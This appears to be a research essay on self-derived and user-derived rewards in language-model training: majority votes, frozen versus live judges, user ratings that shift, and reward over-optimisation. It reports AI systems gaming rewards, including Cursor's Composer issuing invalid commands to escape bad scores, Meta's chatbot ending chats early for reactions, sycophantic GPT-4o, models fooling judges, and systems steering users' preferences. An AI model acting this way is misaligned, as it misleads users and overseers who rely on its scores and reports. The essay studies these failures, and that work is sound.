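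Training on a small set of questions can be safe even when the majority votes are wrong. In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the model strongly preferred a wrong answer. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 and the model was converging on those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two separate competition tests improved.

This allows test-time training, in which a model trains on a test's questions without knowing the answers. When He and colleagues trained the model this way on 40 competition problems, its accuracy on them rose and then held steady, and it also improved on a different competition. In a run on the full DAPO-17k set with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell.

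The gains can exceed the limit in the two-answer example. He and colleagues trained two mathematics models on 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Before training, a vote among 1,024 samples gave the smaller model an accuracy of 37.3%. After training, its average accuracy on a single attempt was 48.9%. For the larger model, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%. Locking in the initial majority answers could not have raised accuracy above that of the initial vote. With only 30 problems, the smaller model's gain amounts to three or four more solved, but the result still counts against the view that self-derived rewards cannot take a model beyond what it already knows.

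### When wrong votes cancel out

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for the early gains. They argue that questions should be analysed together, because a training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch. In the models they measured, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from other questions.

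In five models, the expected updates from majority vote and ground truth, computed on the same answers, pointed in the same direction within measurement error. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still made the right answer more likely for 82% of them.

Wrong votes on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions, so they mostly cancel in a large batch, while updates towards right answers have something in common and add up. To test this, Wilson and colleagues altered ground-truth rewards and measured the cosine between the original and altered updates, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31%, the cosine was −0.13,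 so training would have moved slightly away from the goal.

The errors' effect therefore depends on whether they resemble one another. Answering 0 is the same error on every question, so a larger batch would not cancel it out. Shared errors like this may turn early progress into collapse, but Wilson and colleagues did not follow their runs long enough to see it, reporting results only up to step 20. They also did not explain a sharp rise in the randomness of the model's answers after step 15. They did find that errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

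Ground truth also remained the better reward. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a vote among 64 samples was right 74.7% of the time before training. Majority-vote training raised this to 77.2% in 20 steps, and ground-truth training raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training improved single-attempt accuracy far more, which suggests that much of its benefit came from making the model's answers more consistent.

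### The starting model

A self-derived reward depends on what the model knows before training. In the weak-supervision study, majority vote worked only for the Qwen model with extra mathematical training. The other models either failed to improve or improved and then collapsed.

The study also tested whether different preparation could change this result. Majority-vote training had failed on Llama-3.2-3B, but it produced modest gains after a copy of the model was trained on 43,500 mathematics problems with worked reasoning. The gains were larger when the model was first trained on about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text. Training on the 43,500 problems with only their final solutions didn't help. The study attributes the difference to faithfulness, meaning that the model's reasoning supports its final answer.

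He and colleagues used this dependence as a diagnostic. They ran majority-vote training on seven models with deliberately aggressive settings and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, which ranged from 14 to 195. Larger models did not always last longer, since Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training with ground-truth rewards. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models with ground-truth rewards.

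### A self-judging loop that kept improving

He and colleagues also report a case in which a model judged its own answers and kept improving. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They trained two Qwen base models on 4,000 puzzles. After the model proposed a solution, they prompted it again to check that the solution used the right numbers and reached the target, and they used its verdict as the reward.

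He et al. class this as an external reward because a calculation can show whether a solution is correct. But the model did the checking itself, which makes it a live judge. Around step 200, its accuracy as a judge fell as the policy began to exploit its mistakes. Its accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. Both models did better with this reward than with trajectory-level entropy.

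Countdown suits a self-judge because checking a solution takes a few simple calculations, while finding one requires search. The wording of the checking prompt also mattered. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, and training worked with two different prompts. The base version succeeded with only one, which set out the checks in detail and told the model not to look for its own solution.

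## What happens when users' judgments are the reward?

Users are outside the model, so their ratings are an external target. But what they read can change their minds, and they can stop using the product. Write the average rating of an answer y to a question x at time t as

R_t(x, y) = Σ_u w_t(u) r_t(u, x, y),

where w_t(u) is the share of ratings that come from user u, and r_t(u, x, y) is the rating that this user would give. Ratings can change along with the model in three ways. The same people may come to want different things, which changes r. Different people may stay to give ratings, which changes w. Or r and w may stay the same while the model produces a new kind of answer that people misjudge.

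The target moves only if r or w changes. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like encouragement and half like criticism. An encouraging review of an essay wins approval from 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, while a critical review wins 40% and 70%. Both reviews average 55%. The model then becomes more encouraging, and half of the people who like criticism leave. The encouraging review now averages 63% and the critical one 50%, although the approval rates within each group are the same as before.

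Now suppose no users leave, but the model starts citing invented studies to support its praise. Users who never check references approve of these reviews. They would have approved the same reviews on the first day, so this target is fixed but faulty, like the test suite that never checked for repeated numbers.

Having people re-score saved answers can distinguish the three cases, as re-scoring did for judges that share weights with the model. If the original raters score an old answer differently than before, their tastes have changed. If they score it the same but current users as a group score it differently, the mix of raters has changed. If both groups score it as before while new answers get worse, people are misjudging the new answers. Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the model, so attributing a change to the model requires a comparison group that used a different model.

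### Do users change?

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of one Llama model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

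In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. The models never changed, so the trend came from the participants and their conversations. Helpfulness ratings showed no such trend.

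Here the later ratings are arguably the better ones. Training on first impressions would reward warmth too much, and fresh ratings would partly correct this. But Kirk and colleagues also found that people became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and that this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. They describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking". A company that rewarded its model for return visits could therefore push it towards warmth even as users' ratings of that warmth declined.

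In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This gap overstates how much talking to the AI attracted people to it, because 63–70% of participants had already chosen the AI before the conversation. Most of the difference came from people who turned away from the AI after talking to a human.

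Shi and colleagues also found that people who had wanted an AI rated its empathy higher than people who had wanted a human, although an automated analysis found the AI's replies equally empathetic in both groups. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily chats shifted preferences away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were about personal matters. Together these results suggest a feedback loop in which using AI changes people's preferences, which in turn change their ratings, though Shi and colleagues did not complete the loop by retraining a model on the ratings.

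Using a model may also change what people compare it with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that randomly assigned participants to use a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI, over an extended period. If talking to friends becomes less satisfying, a chatbot may seem better by comparison even if it hasn't improved.

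### Rewards that depend on a changeable preference

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. The standard model of reinforcement learning has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

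(s_t, θ_t), a_t → (s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}).

Here s is the state of the world and a is the action. "Maximise reward" is now incomplete, because it doesn't specify which θ should be used for scoring.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob doesn't want them and scores the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Showing him three in a row earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each is scored by his judgment at the time. The same three theories earn −300 by his original judgment and +300 by his final judgment.

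Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of completing the instruction.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping them develop further |
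| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | May leave the system unable to do much |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

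The initial reward is a fixed target, but a system that maximises it may still influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step −10. Fixing the target removes the incentive to change people to get better scores, but satisfying their original preferences can still change them. And if Bob is already a believer when the scoring is fixed, the system would work to keep him one.

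Real-time reward creates the opposite danger, because influencing a user may lower reward once and then raise it at every later step. The further ahead the system looks, the more attractive influence becomes. Carroll and colleagues prove this for an irreversible change between two preference states. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. In Bob's case, the change becomes worthwhile at the third step.

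Shortening the system's planning horizon isn't a reliable fix. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it for that reason.

### When can a learner steer its own reward?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, asked what would prevent a system from steering the process that teaches it its reward function. In their example, a child can ask either parent which career to pursue and will adopt the first answer as the goal. Being a banker is worth 10 if banking is the goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is the goal.

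They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not alter. Let h be the full history of actions and observations, and μ a possible environment. The condition is that some rule P(R | μ), linking environments to reward functions, satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

for every reward function R and every history h. The history may then tell the learner which environment it is in, but it has no other effect on the reward. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

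A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the expected reward function be the same whatever the learner does. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the expected result towards banking. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the child's career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child can get the easier goal, banking, by asking the mother.

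Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards if the set of possible environments is large enough. Unriggability alone still permits odd behaviour. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program gets its reward for a white win or a black win, matching the side it will play. The program can reverse which toss result leads to which reward before the coin is tossed. The two rewards remain equally likely, but the program now gets its reward for losing, which is much easier.

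Riggable processes can go wrong in worse ways. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. One agent could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money, but it first walked to the mother to hear the answer it expected, and earned 9.5. Another knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them, remained officially undecided, and took the money. It expected a reward of 4.9 by its own calculation, but got −0.1 under the correct reward function.

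User ratings are riggable if the model's answers affect what people want or who stays to give ratings. If people's tastes were fixed, the model couldn't shift the standard they judge by, even if flattery always fooled them into rating answers too highly. Armstrong and colleagues' conditions therefore prevent the model from changing the reward function, but don't ensure that the reward function is correct.

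Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that people would have supplied if the system had never been switched on. For a chatbot, the nearest practical equivalent might be ratings from people who have never used it. But retraining on live feedback is a process that humans can modify while the system is running, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that such a process will almost certainly be riggable.

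### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results.

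The GPT-4o update seems to have exploited tastes that people already had. The thumbs data came from before the release, and the update was fully available for only a few days, so it had little time to change what users wanted. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. That fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that first impressions mislead. But OpenAI's longer account includes no repeated ratings from the same users, so it can't show whether their preferences changed. It also doesn't measure how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

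### Meta's experiments with user reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on the Love score. They showed each version to randomly chosen users and collected at least a million prompts per version.

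| Weight on Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a Love reaction (a heart) at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every turn. It was clearly exploiting a fixed pattern, since the reward model didn't change during the test and random assignment gave each version a similar mix of users. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the Love reactions those versions received. Such accurate predictions would have been unlikely if users' tastes had shifted quickly.

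Han and colleagues' data suggest that the mix of raters may change over time. Users whose share of thumbs-down ratings on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. If dissatisfied people leave sooner, later ratings will come disproportionately from satisfied ones. The link between ratings and later activity is only a correlation, and Han and colleagues did not test whether training on users' reactions made it stronger.

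*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project at Meta that repeated the cycle of release, data collection and retraining. The project produced 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth.

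Version 12 was the exception. In 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The error was in the reward model that stood in for users, not in users' own judgments. The team afterwards treated win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

New kinds of conversation are a better explanation than new tastes for one reward model's drop in accuracy. The model, trained on data up to September 2024, predicted human preferences in live chats with 60.8% accuracy on the September data but only 50–51%, no better than chance, on data from the next three months. However, a model trained on all the data up to December reached 64.4% on the September set. If people had reversed their opinions about the same replies, learning the new preferences should have lowered accuracy on the old ones. The preferences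 also came from trained annotators whose guidelines stayed largely constant.

The engagement figures could more easily reflect changes in what users want. Engagement depth is an average over people who used the product at all that week, so it can rise because light users leave. Meta also tracked breadth, which would fall in that case. Neither measure can distinguish a version that people enjoy more from one that makes them want more. The training rewarded one reply at a time, so it gave no credit for changing a user's later preferences. Choosing between versions by a week of behaviour does reward such changes, because any that happen during that week count towards the result.

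Nie and colleagues used predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate replies for the training data. They found that thumbs-ups cluster around polite farewells and concrete final answers, so using the predictions directly as a reward for reinforcement learning would discourage useful clarifying questions.

### A new model every five hours

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a much faster loop for Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

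Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The grid agent had similarly avoided bad scores by staying away from its parents. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it computed the reward.

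Neither trick depended on users changing their minds. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain, because people who are trying to get work done will notice. That is plausible for code that fails to run but less certain for code with hidden faults, since a programmer who comes to trust Composer may check less and keep a larger share of its edits even if the code has not improved. Cursor reports no test for this, such as having programmers who are new to Composer review the same edits.

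### Should a good assistant follow changing preferences?

One reply is that users should want the reward to change as they do. People learn, recover from illness and change their minds, and an assistant that held them to last year's wishes would be a bad one. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences, which might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Tutoring and therapy are largely meant to change the user.

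A reward based on current approval does not distinguish a change the user would have made anyway from one the assistant caused. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. Respecting the new request may be reasonable. But an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy without them. She would end up content, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

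Including the user's current preference in the question makes the target formally fixed, because the rule "give Alice what she now wants" stays the same while her wants change. Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which of her preferences should count. It also breaks another premise of the stability argument, that the mix of questions stays the same, because the assistant can now raise its reward by changing what Alice wants, and therefore the questions it receives.

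So the reply justifies updating the target when people change, but not rewarding the assistant for changing them. Telling the two apart requires a measure of benefit other than approval, which Kirk and colleagues had. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more attached to the AI and more inclined to seek its company in future, but their psychological and social health showed no discernible benefit.

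## Does freezing the judge work as well as using an outside checker?

Freezing the judge is a simple way to stop it from changing with the model. Engineers can store the judge's verdicts, such as the majority answer to each training question, and use them as an answer key. Or they can store a copy of the judge's weights and use it to score the model's outputs. Both methods give a fixed target, but if the judge is a copy of the starting model, neither adds knowledge the model lacked.

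Frozen judges help separate two explanations of why outside checkers work. If a loop stays stable because its target is fixed, a frozen copy of the model should do about as well as an answer key. If the target's correctness matters more, the copy should do worse. Three experiments compared frozen judges with live ones, and their results seem to conflict at first.

### Stored majority votes

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied live majority votes as a reward, a method they called Self-Rewarded Training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems and was rewarded for each answer that matched the most common one for that problem. They trained the model on three problem sets and tested it on three competitions.

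On two of the sets, training with the live vote matched the best accuracy of training with true answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy with the live vote rose at a similar rate at first, peaked at about 400 to 600 steps, and then fell, while accuracy with true answers kept rising. The live-vote peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached. A full pass through DAPO's 17,398 problems takes about 1,087 steps at this batch size, so the decline began before any problem came up again.

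The measured reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour maximises the reward under a live vote.

They then had the starting model vote on the problems before training and used the winning answers as fixed labels. According to the paper's first version, training became much more stable and the model performed about as well as with the live vote, so updating the labels had brought little benefit.

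This experiment is close to the control that He and colleagues' comparison lacked. The stored votes contain the same kinds of mistakes as the first live votes, but they don't change. The model also kept writing new answers. In He and colleagues' run with stored votes, the answers were stored too, and accuracy dropped to zero. The experiment is good evidence that a changing target can itself cause collapse, though it covers only one model. It doesn't show that stored votes can replace true answers, because they matched the live vote, which fell well short of true answers on DAPO.

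The theory for a single question can't explain why frozen and live votes differ. In the two-answer example, both give the same path because the majority never changes. The convergence proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also treats one question at a time. Freezing the votes matters across questions because it stops a model from earning full reward by giving every question the same answer. Suppose the stored key covers 100 problems and its most common answer appears three times. A model that gives this answer to every problem earns an average reward of 0.03, but would earn 1.00 under a live vote. A model that matches the key on 60 problems earns 0.60.

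Shafayat and colleagues found two other ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of DAPO was enough, because accuracy on the different tests peaked at nearly the same step. The other was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the starting model's accuracy or by how large a majority of its answers agreed. Live-vote training on these problems kept working for three passes and nearly matched training on all of DAPO with true answers. Live-vote training can therefore keep working much longer when the first votes are more reliable.

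### A frozen confidence score

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports the opposite result. Its method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-word distributions are from uniform. In the main experiment, the live model provided the score. Training Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 math problems raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when an answer key supplied the rewards. On a separate programming test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the answer key lowered it to 8.5%.

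*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* then compared the live scorer with a frozen copy of the starting model, using 224 answers per update. Around step 100, the policy trained against the frozen scorer began adding an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answers. The answers suddenly became longer and accuracy collapsed. Training with the live scorer remained stable and did not produce this behaviour.

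The policy can raise its reward by adding an easy worked example to its answer, because self-certainty is an average over all the words in the answer. If the words in an ordinary attempt at a hard problem score 10 on average and the words in the easy example score 14, an answer with 200 words of each scores 12. The reward rises by a fifth although the policy is no better at the hard problem, and the same addition works for every question.

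The paper attributes the live scorer's success to its changing along with the policy, but does not isolate how this helps. Training may make the live model more confident in its ordinary solutions, which would reduce the advantage of adding easy text. If ordinary words came to score 13, the easy text in the worked example would raise the average by only 0.5 instead of 2. A frozen scorer would keep giving those words their old score.

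The live scorer's target may also have become more accurate because it changed during training. After training, the model's self-certainty separated its right and wrong answers on MATH-500 better than self-certainty did for a model trained with the answer key.

Live self-certainty is not safe in general. It collapsed in every setting of the weak-supervision study and declined slowly in He and colleagues' experiments. It also collapsed in the Intuitor experiments when the score was optimised directly as a loss function, which adds the second gradient term from the product rule. The evidence that live scoring works better than frozen scoring comes from a single comparison over a limited number of steps. The Intuitor researchers expect larger runs to need periodic updates to the scorer, or a mixture of frozen and live scoring.

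### Frozen model judges and a rule-based checker

Soft-SVeRL, the checklist method by Dash and colleagues, allows a comparison of several judges of different quality. The researchers trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions such as keeping to a word limit or leaving out a particular word. The 56,339 training prompts used only requirements that a program could check, so the researchers could compare the model judges with a rule-based checker.

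For the model judges, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist before training began. The judge then answered yes or no to each item, and the basic reward was the share of items it accepted:

R(x, y) = (1/K) Σ_k v_k(x, y),

where K is the number of items and v_k is 1 if the judge accepts item k and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3 if the judge makes no mistakes. Dash and colleagues measured true performance on IFEval, a test with 541 prompts, using fixed rules.

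| Judge | Fixed? | Training step | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0 | 73.9% |
| Model in training, no safeguards | No | 400 | 55.1% |
| Model in training, best safeguards | No | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen starting model | Yes | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 200 | 84.0% |
| Rule-based checker | Yes | 200 | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 500 | 84.2% |
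| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 500 | 85.0% |
| Rule-based checker | Yes | 500 | 88.9% |

The results at step 200 are the most informative because all four judges were fixed and the models had trained for the same number of steps, yet the models' scores differ by more than 13 points. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge left performance unchanged, while using either of the two larger models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family produced large gains. The frozen copy also avoided the severe decline seen with the unprotected live judge, but the live judge's result comes from step 400, so the two runs are not directly comparable.

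Self-judging is difficult even before the judge changes. Dash and colleagues suggest this is because the generator and the judge start with the same biases, so the model may be most likely to overrate the answers that are easiest for it to write. Freezing a copy of the model as the judge would stop the judge from becoming more lenient, but it would also preserve these biases and give the policy little new information.

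The rule-based checker did better partly because it worked from the true list of requirements, whereas the model judges used a checklist that DeepSeek-R1 had inferred from the prompt. When Dash and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the true list, its step-200 result rose from 82.4% to 85.9%, closing most of the gap to the checker's 87.2%. With checklists written by the starting model, the result was only 75.1%. A poor checklist can therefore limit a frozen judge as much as poor judging ability can.

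### How an inaccurate judge can still help

The GPT-OSS judges made many mistakes. In a test on answers from the starting model, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 87.3% of the items that an answer satisfied, but also 28.3% of those it did not. Let p be the acceptance rate for satisfied items and q the rejection rate for the rest. The chance that the judge accepts an item is then

(1 − q) + (p + q − 1)Y,

where Y is 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if not. Satisfying an item raises this chance by p + q − 1, which is 0.59 here. On a five-item checklist, fixing one failed item adds about 0.12 to the expected reward. The constant part, 1 − q, goes to every answer alike, so it disappears when the training procedure subtracts the group average.

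A single verdict on the whole answer gave a much weaker signal. By the same measure, answers that met all the requirements and answers that didn't differed by only 0.14. Training with whole-answer verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B reached 80.8% on IFEval, compared with 84.2% for the checklist. With the larger judge, whole-answer verdicts did slightly better than the checklist, at 85.6% against 85.0%.

The formula assumes that p and q stay the same as the policy changes. If the policy finds a style of answer that fools the judge, q falls for those answers and the signal weakens or reverses. The error rates came from the starting model's answers, so they don't show how far the judges' accuracy fell during training. But the gains on IFEval show that the rewards remained useful for 500 steps.

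### Safeguards for a live judge

Dash and colleagues also tried to keep the live judge useful. They had the model judge each item several times and used the share of yes votes to reduce random error. They then added two terms to the training objective:

J(θ) = J_gen(θ) + λ_v J_ver(θ) − λ_p J_part(θ).

The first term rewards good answers. The second trains the model as a judge, partly on examples with known labels and partly on its own recent answers. For the model's own answers, an item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are yes, and as failed if at most 37.5% are. The third term penalizes saying yes too readily. It applies to items that received at least one yes vote in answers that did not pass the whole checklist.

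With labelled examples, three votes per item and a strong penalty, the model scored 74.8% after 100 steps. Weakening the penalty raised this to 75.6%, because a penalty that is too strong can also suppress correct "yes" verdicts. Adding the model's own recent answers brought it to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three brought it to 77.0%.

This protected live judge did better than the frozen copy of the starting model, even though the run with the frozen copy had twice as many training steps. The live judge's labelled examples gave it information that the frozen copy lacked, so the result can't be credited to self-judgment alone. A test of 100 steps is also too short to show whether the safeguards would prevent a slower collapse.

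### Do stored answers leave less to exploit?

The results may conflict because a policy has far more room to exploit a frozen function that scores free text than a stored answer key. A key for mathematics rewards only one final answer per question. The policy can learn the key's mistakes, but it can't raise its reward by changing its style or adding text. The self-certainty scorer gave a score to any text, including text that the starting model would almost never have written.

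This fits the first two experiments well. Stored votes removed the reward for giving one answer to everything, while the frozen confidence score still rewarded irrelevant text. But the experiments also used different models, data and training algorithms. A cleaner test would use the same starting model and questions in two separate runs, one rewarded by the model's own stored votes and the other by a frozen copy that reads its full answers.

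Soft-SVeRL shows that the explanation needs refining, because its frozen judges also read free text, yet training with the GPT-OSS judges produced steady gains. Their checklists covered particular requirements, and each item could earn at most 1, whereas self-certainty measured something not directly connected to the question. Stability depends on how easily the policy can raise its score without doing the task, which free text makes possible but not inevitable.

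Even a yes-or-no judge can be easy to fool when it has no reference answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using model judgments, under conditions that suppressed written reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, the gap between the two could have been at most 80 points, and it reached 74. Models that are rarely right therefore have the most room to gain by fooling the judge.

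The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in producing them, across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and at sizes up to 14 billion parameters. When Zhou required judges from all three families to agree, they still accepted 55% of these errors. Training directly against the combined judges did not solve the problem either. A judge with separate weights is outside the loop, but it may miss the same errors as the model being trained.

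As of October 2026, researchers had not settled when label-free training works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. The three experiments do show that frozen judges don't always beat live ones. Freezing prevents the judge from drifting, but its effect on performance depends on which errors the judge still makes and whether the policy can find them.

### A teacher that changes slowly

A judge can also fall between frozen and live. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, took majority votes from a teacher, a second copy of the model that follows the policy slowly. After each step, the teacher's new weights are a weighted average:

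teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy.

The value of α rises towards 1 during training, so the teacher changes quickly at first and hardly at all by the end. If the policy suddenly starts giving the same answer to every question, it gets little reward, because the teacher has not yet done the same. The delay makes this shortcut harder to reach but doesn't remove it, since a teacher that eventually came to match the policy would reward the repeated answer.

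The slow teacher's results were mixed but mostly favourable. After training on the MATH problem set, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 53.5% on a set of competition problems with the slow teacher, compared with 49.1% with an ordinary live vote and 54.2% with true answers. On the harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it scored 14.5% with the slow teacher and 15.8% with the live vote.

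Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without a separate teacher. They reworded each question and used the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. This helps if a wrong answer depends on the wording. But a model that gives one answer to everything would still get the full reward, so the method again makes the shortcut harder to find without removing the reward for it.

The timing of the teacher's updates may matter more than its age. In *Temporal Coupling and Stability in Self On-Policy Distillation*, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a related method in which a model learns to imitate an earlier version of itself. They found that stable learning depended on freezing the teacher completely between updates.

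### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

Reward models are the most widely used frozen judges. They learn from comparisons between existing answers, then score answers that training has made very different. If the policy keeps raising the predicted score, the true quality of its answers can eventually fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and the Intuitor paper cites their work to explain why it tested a frozen scorer.

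Let r be the reward model's score and h the average score that people would give. Then

E[r] = E[h] + E[r − h],

where the averages are over the policy's current answers. The last term is the amount by which the reward model overrates those answers. Training raises the total, and nothing in the update distinguishes better answers from overrated ones. The last term may be close to zero at first, because the reward model learned from similar answers. It grows as the policy moves towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

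Meta's chatbot that learned to say goodbye too early was a 2025 example of reward hacking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same problem in clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained a policy on the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising, but its results on external tests eventually declined. Habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most of the answers and even appeared in the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score directly.

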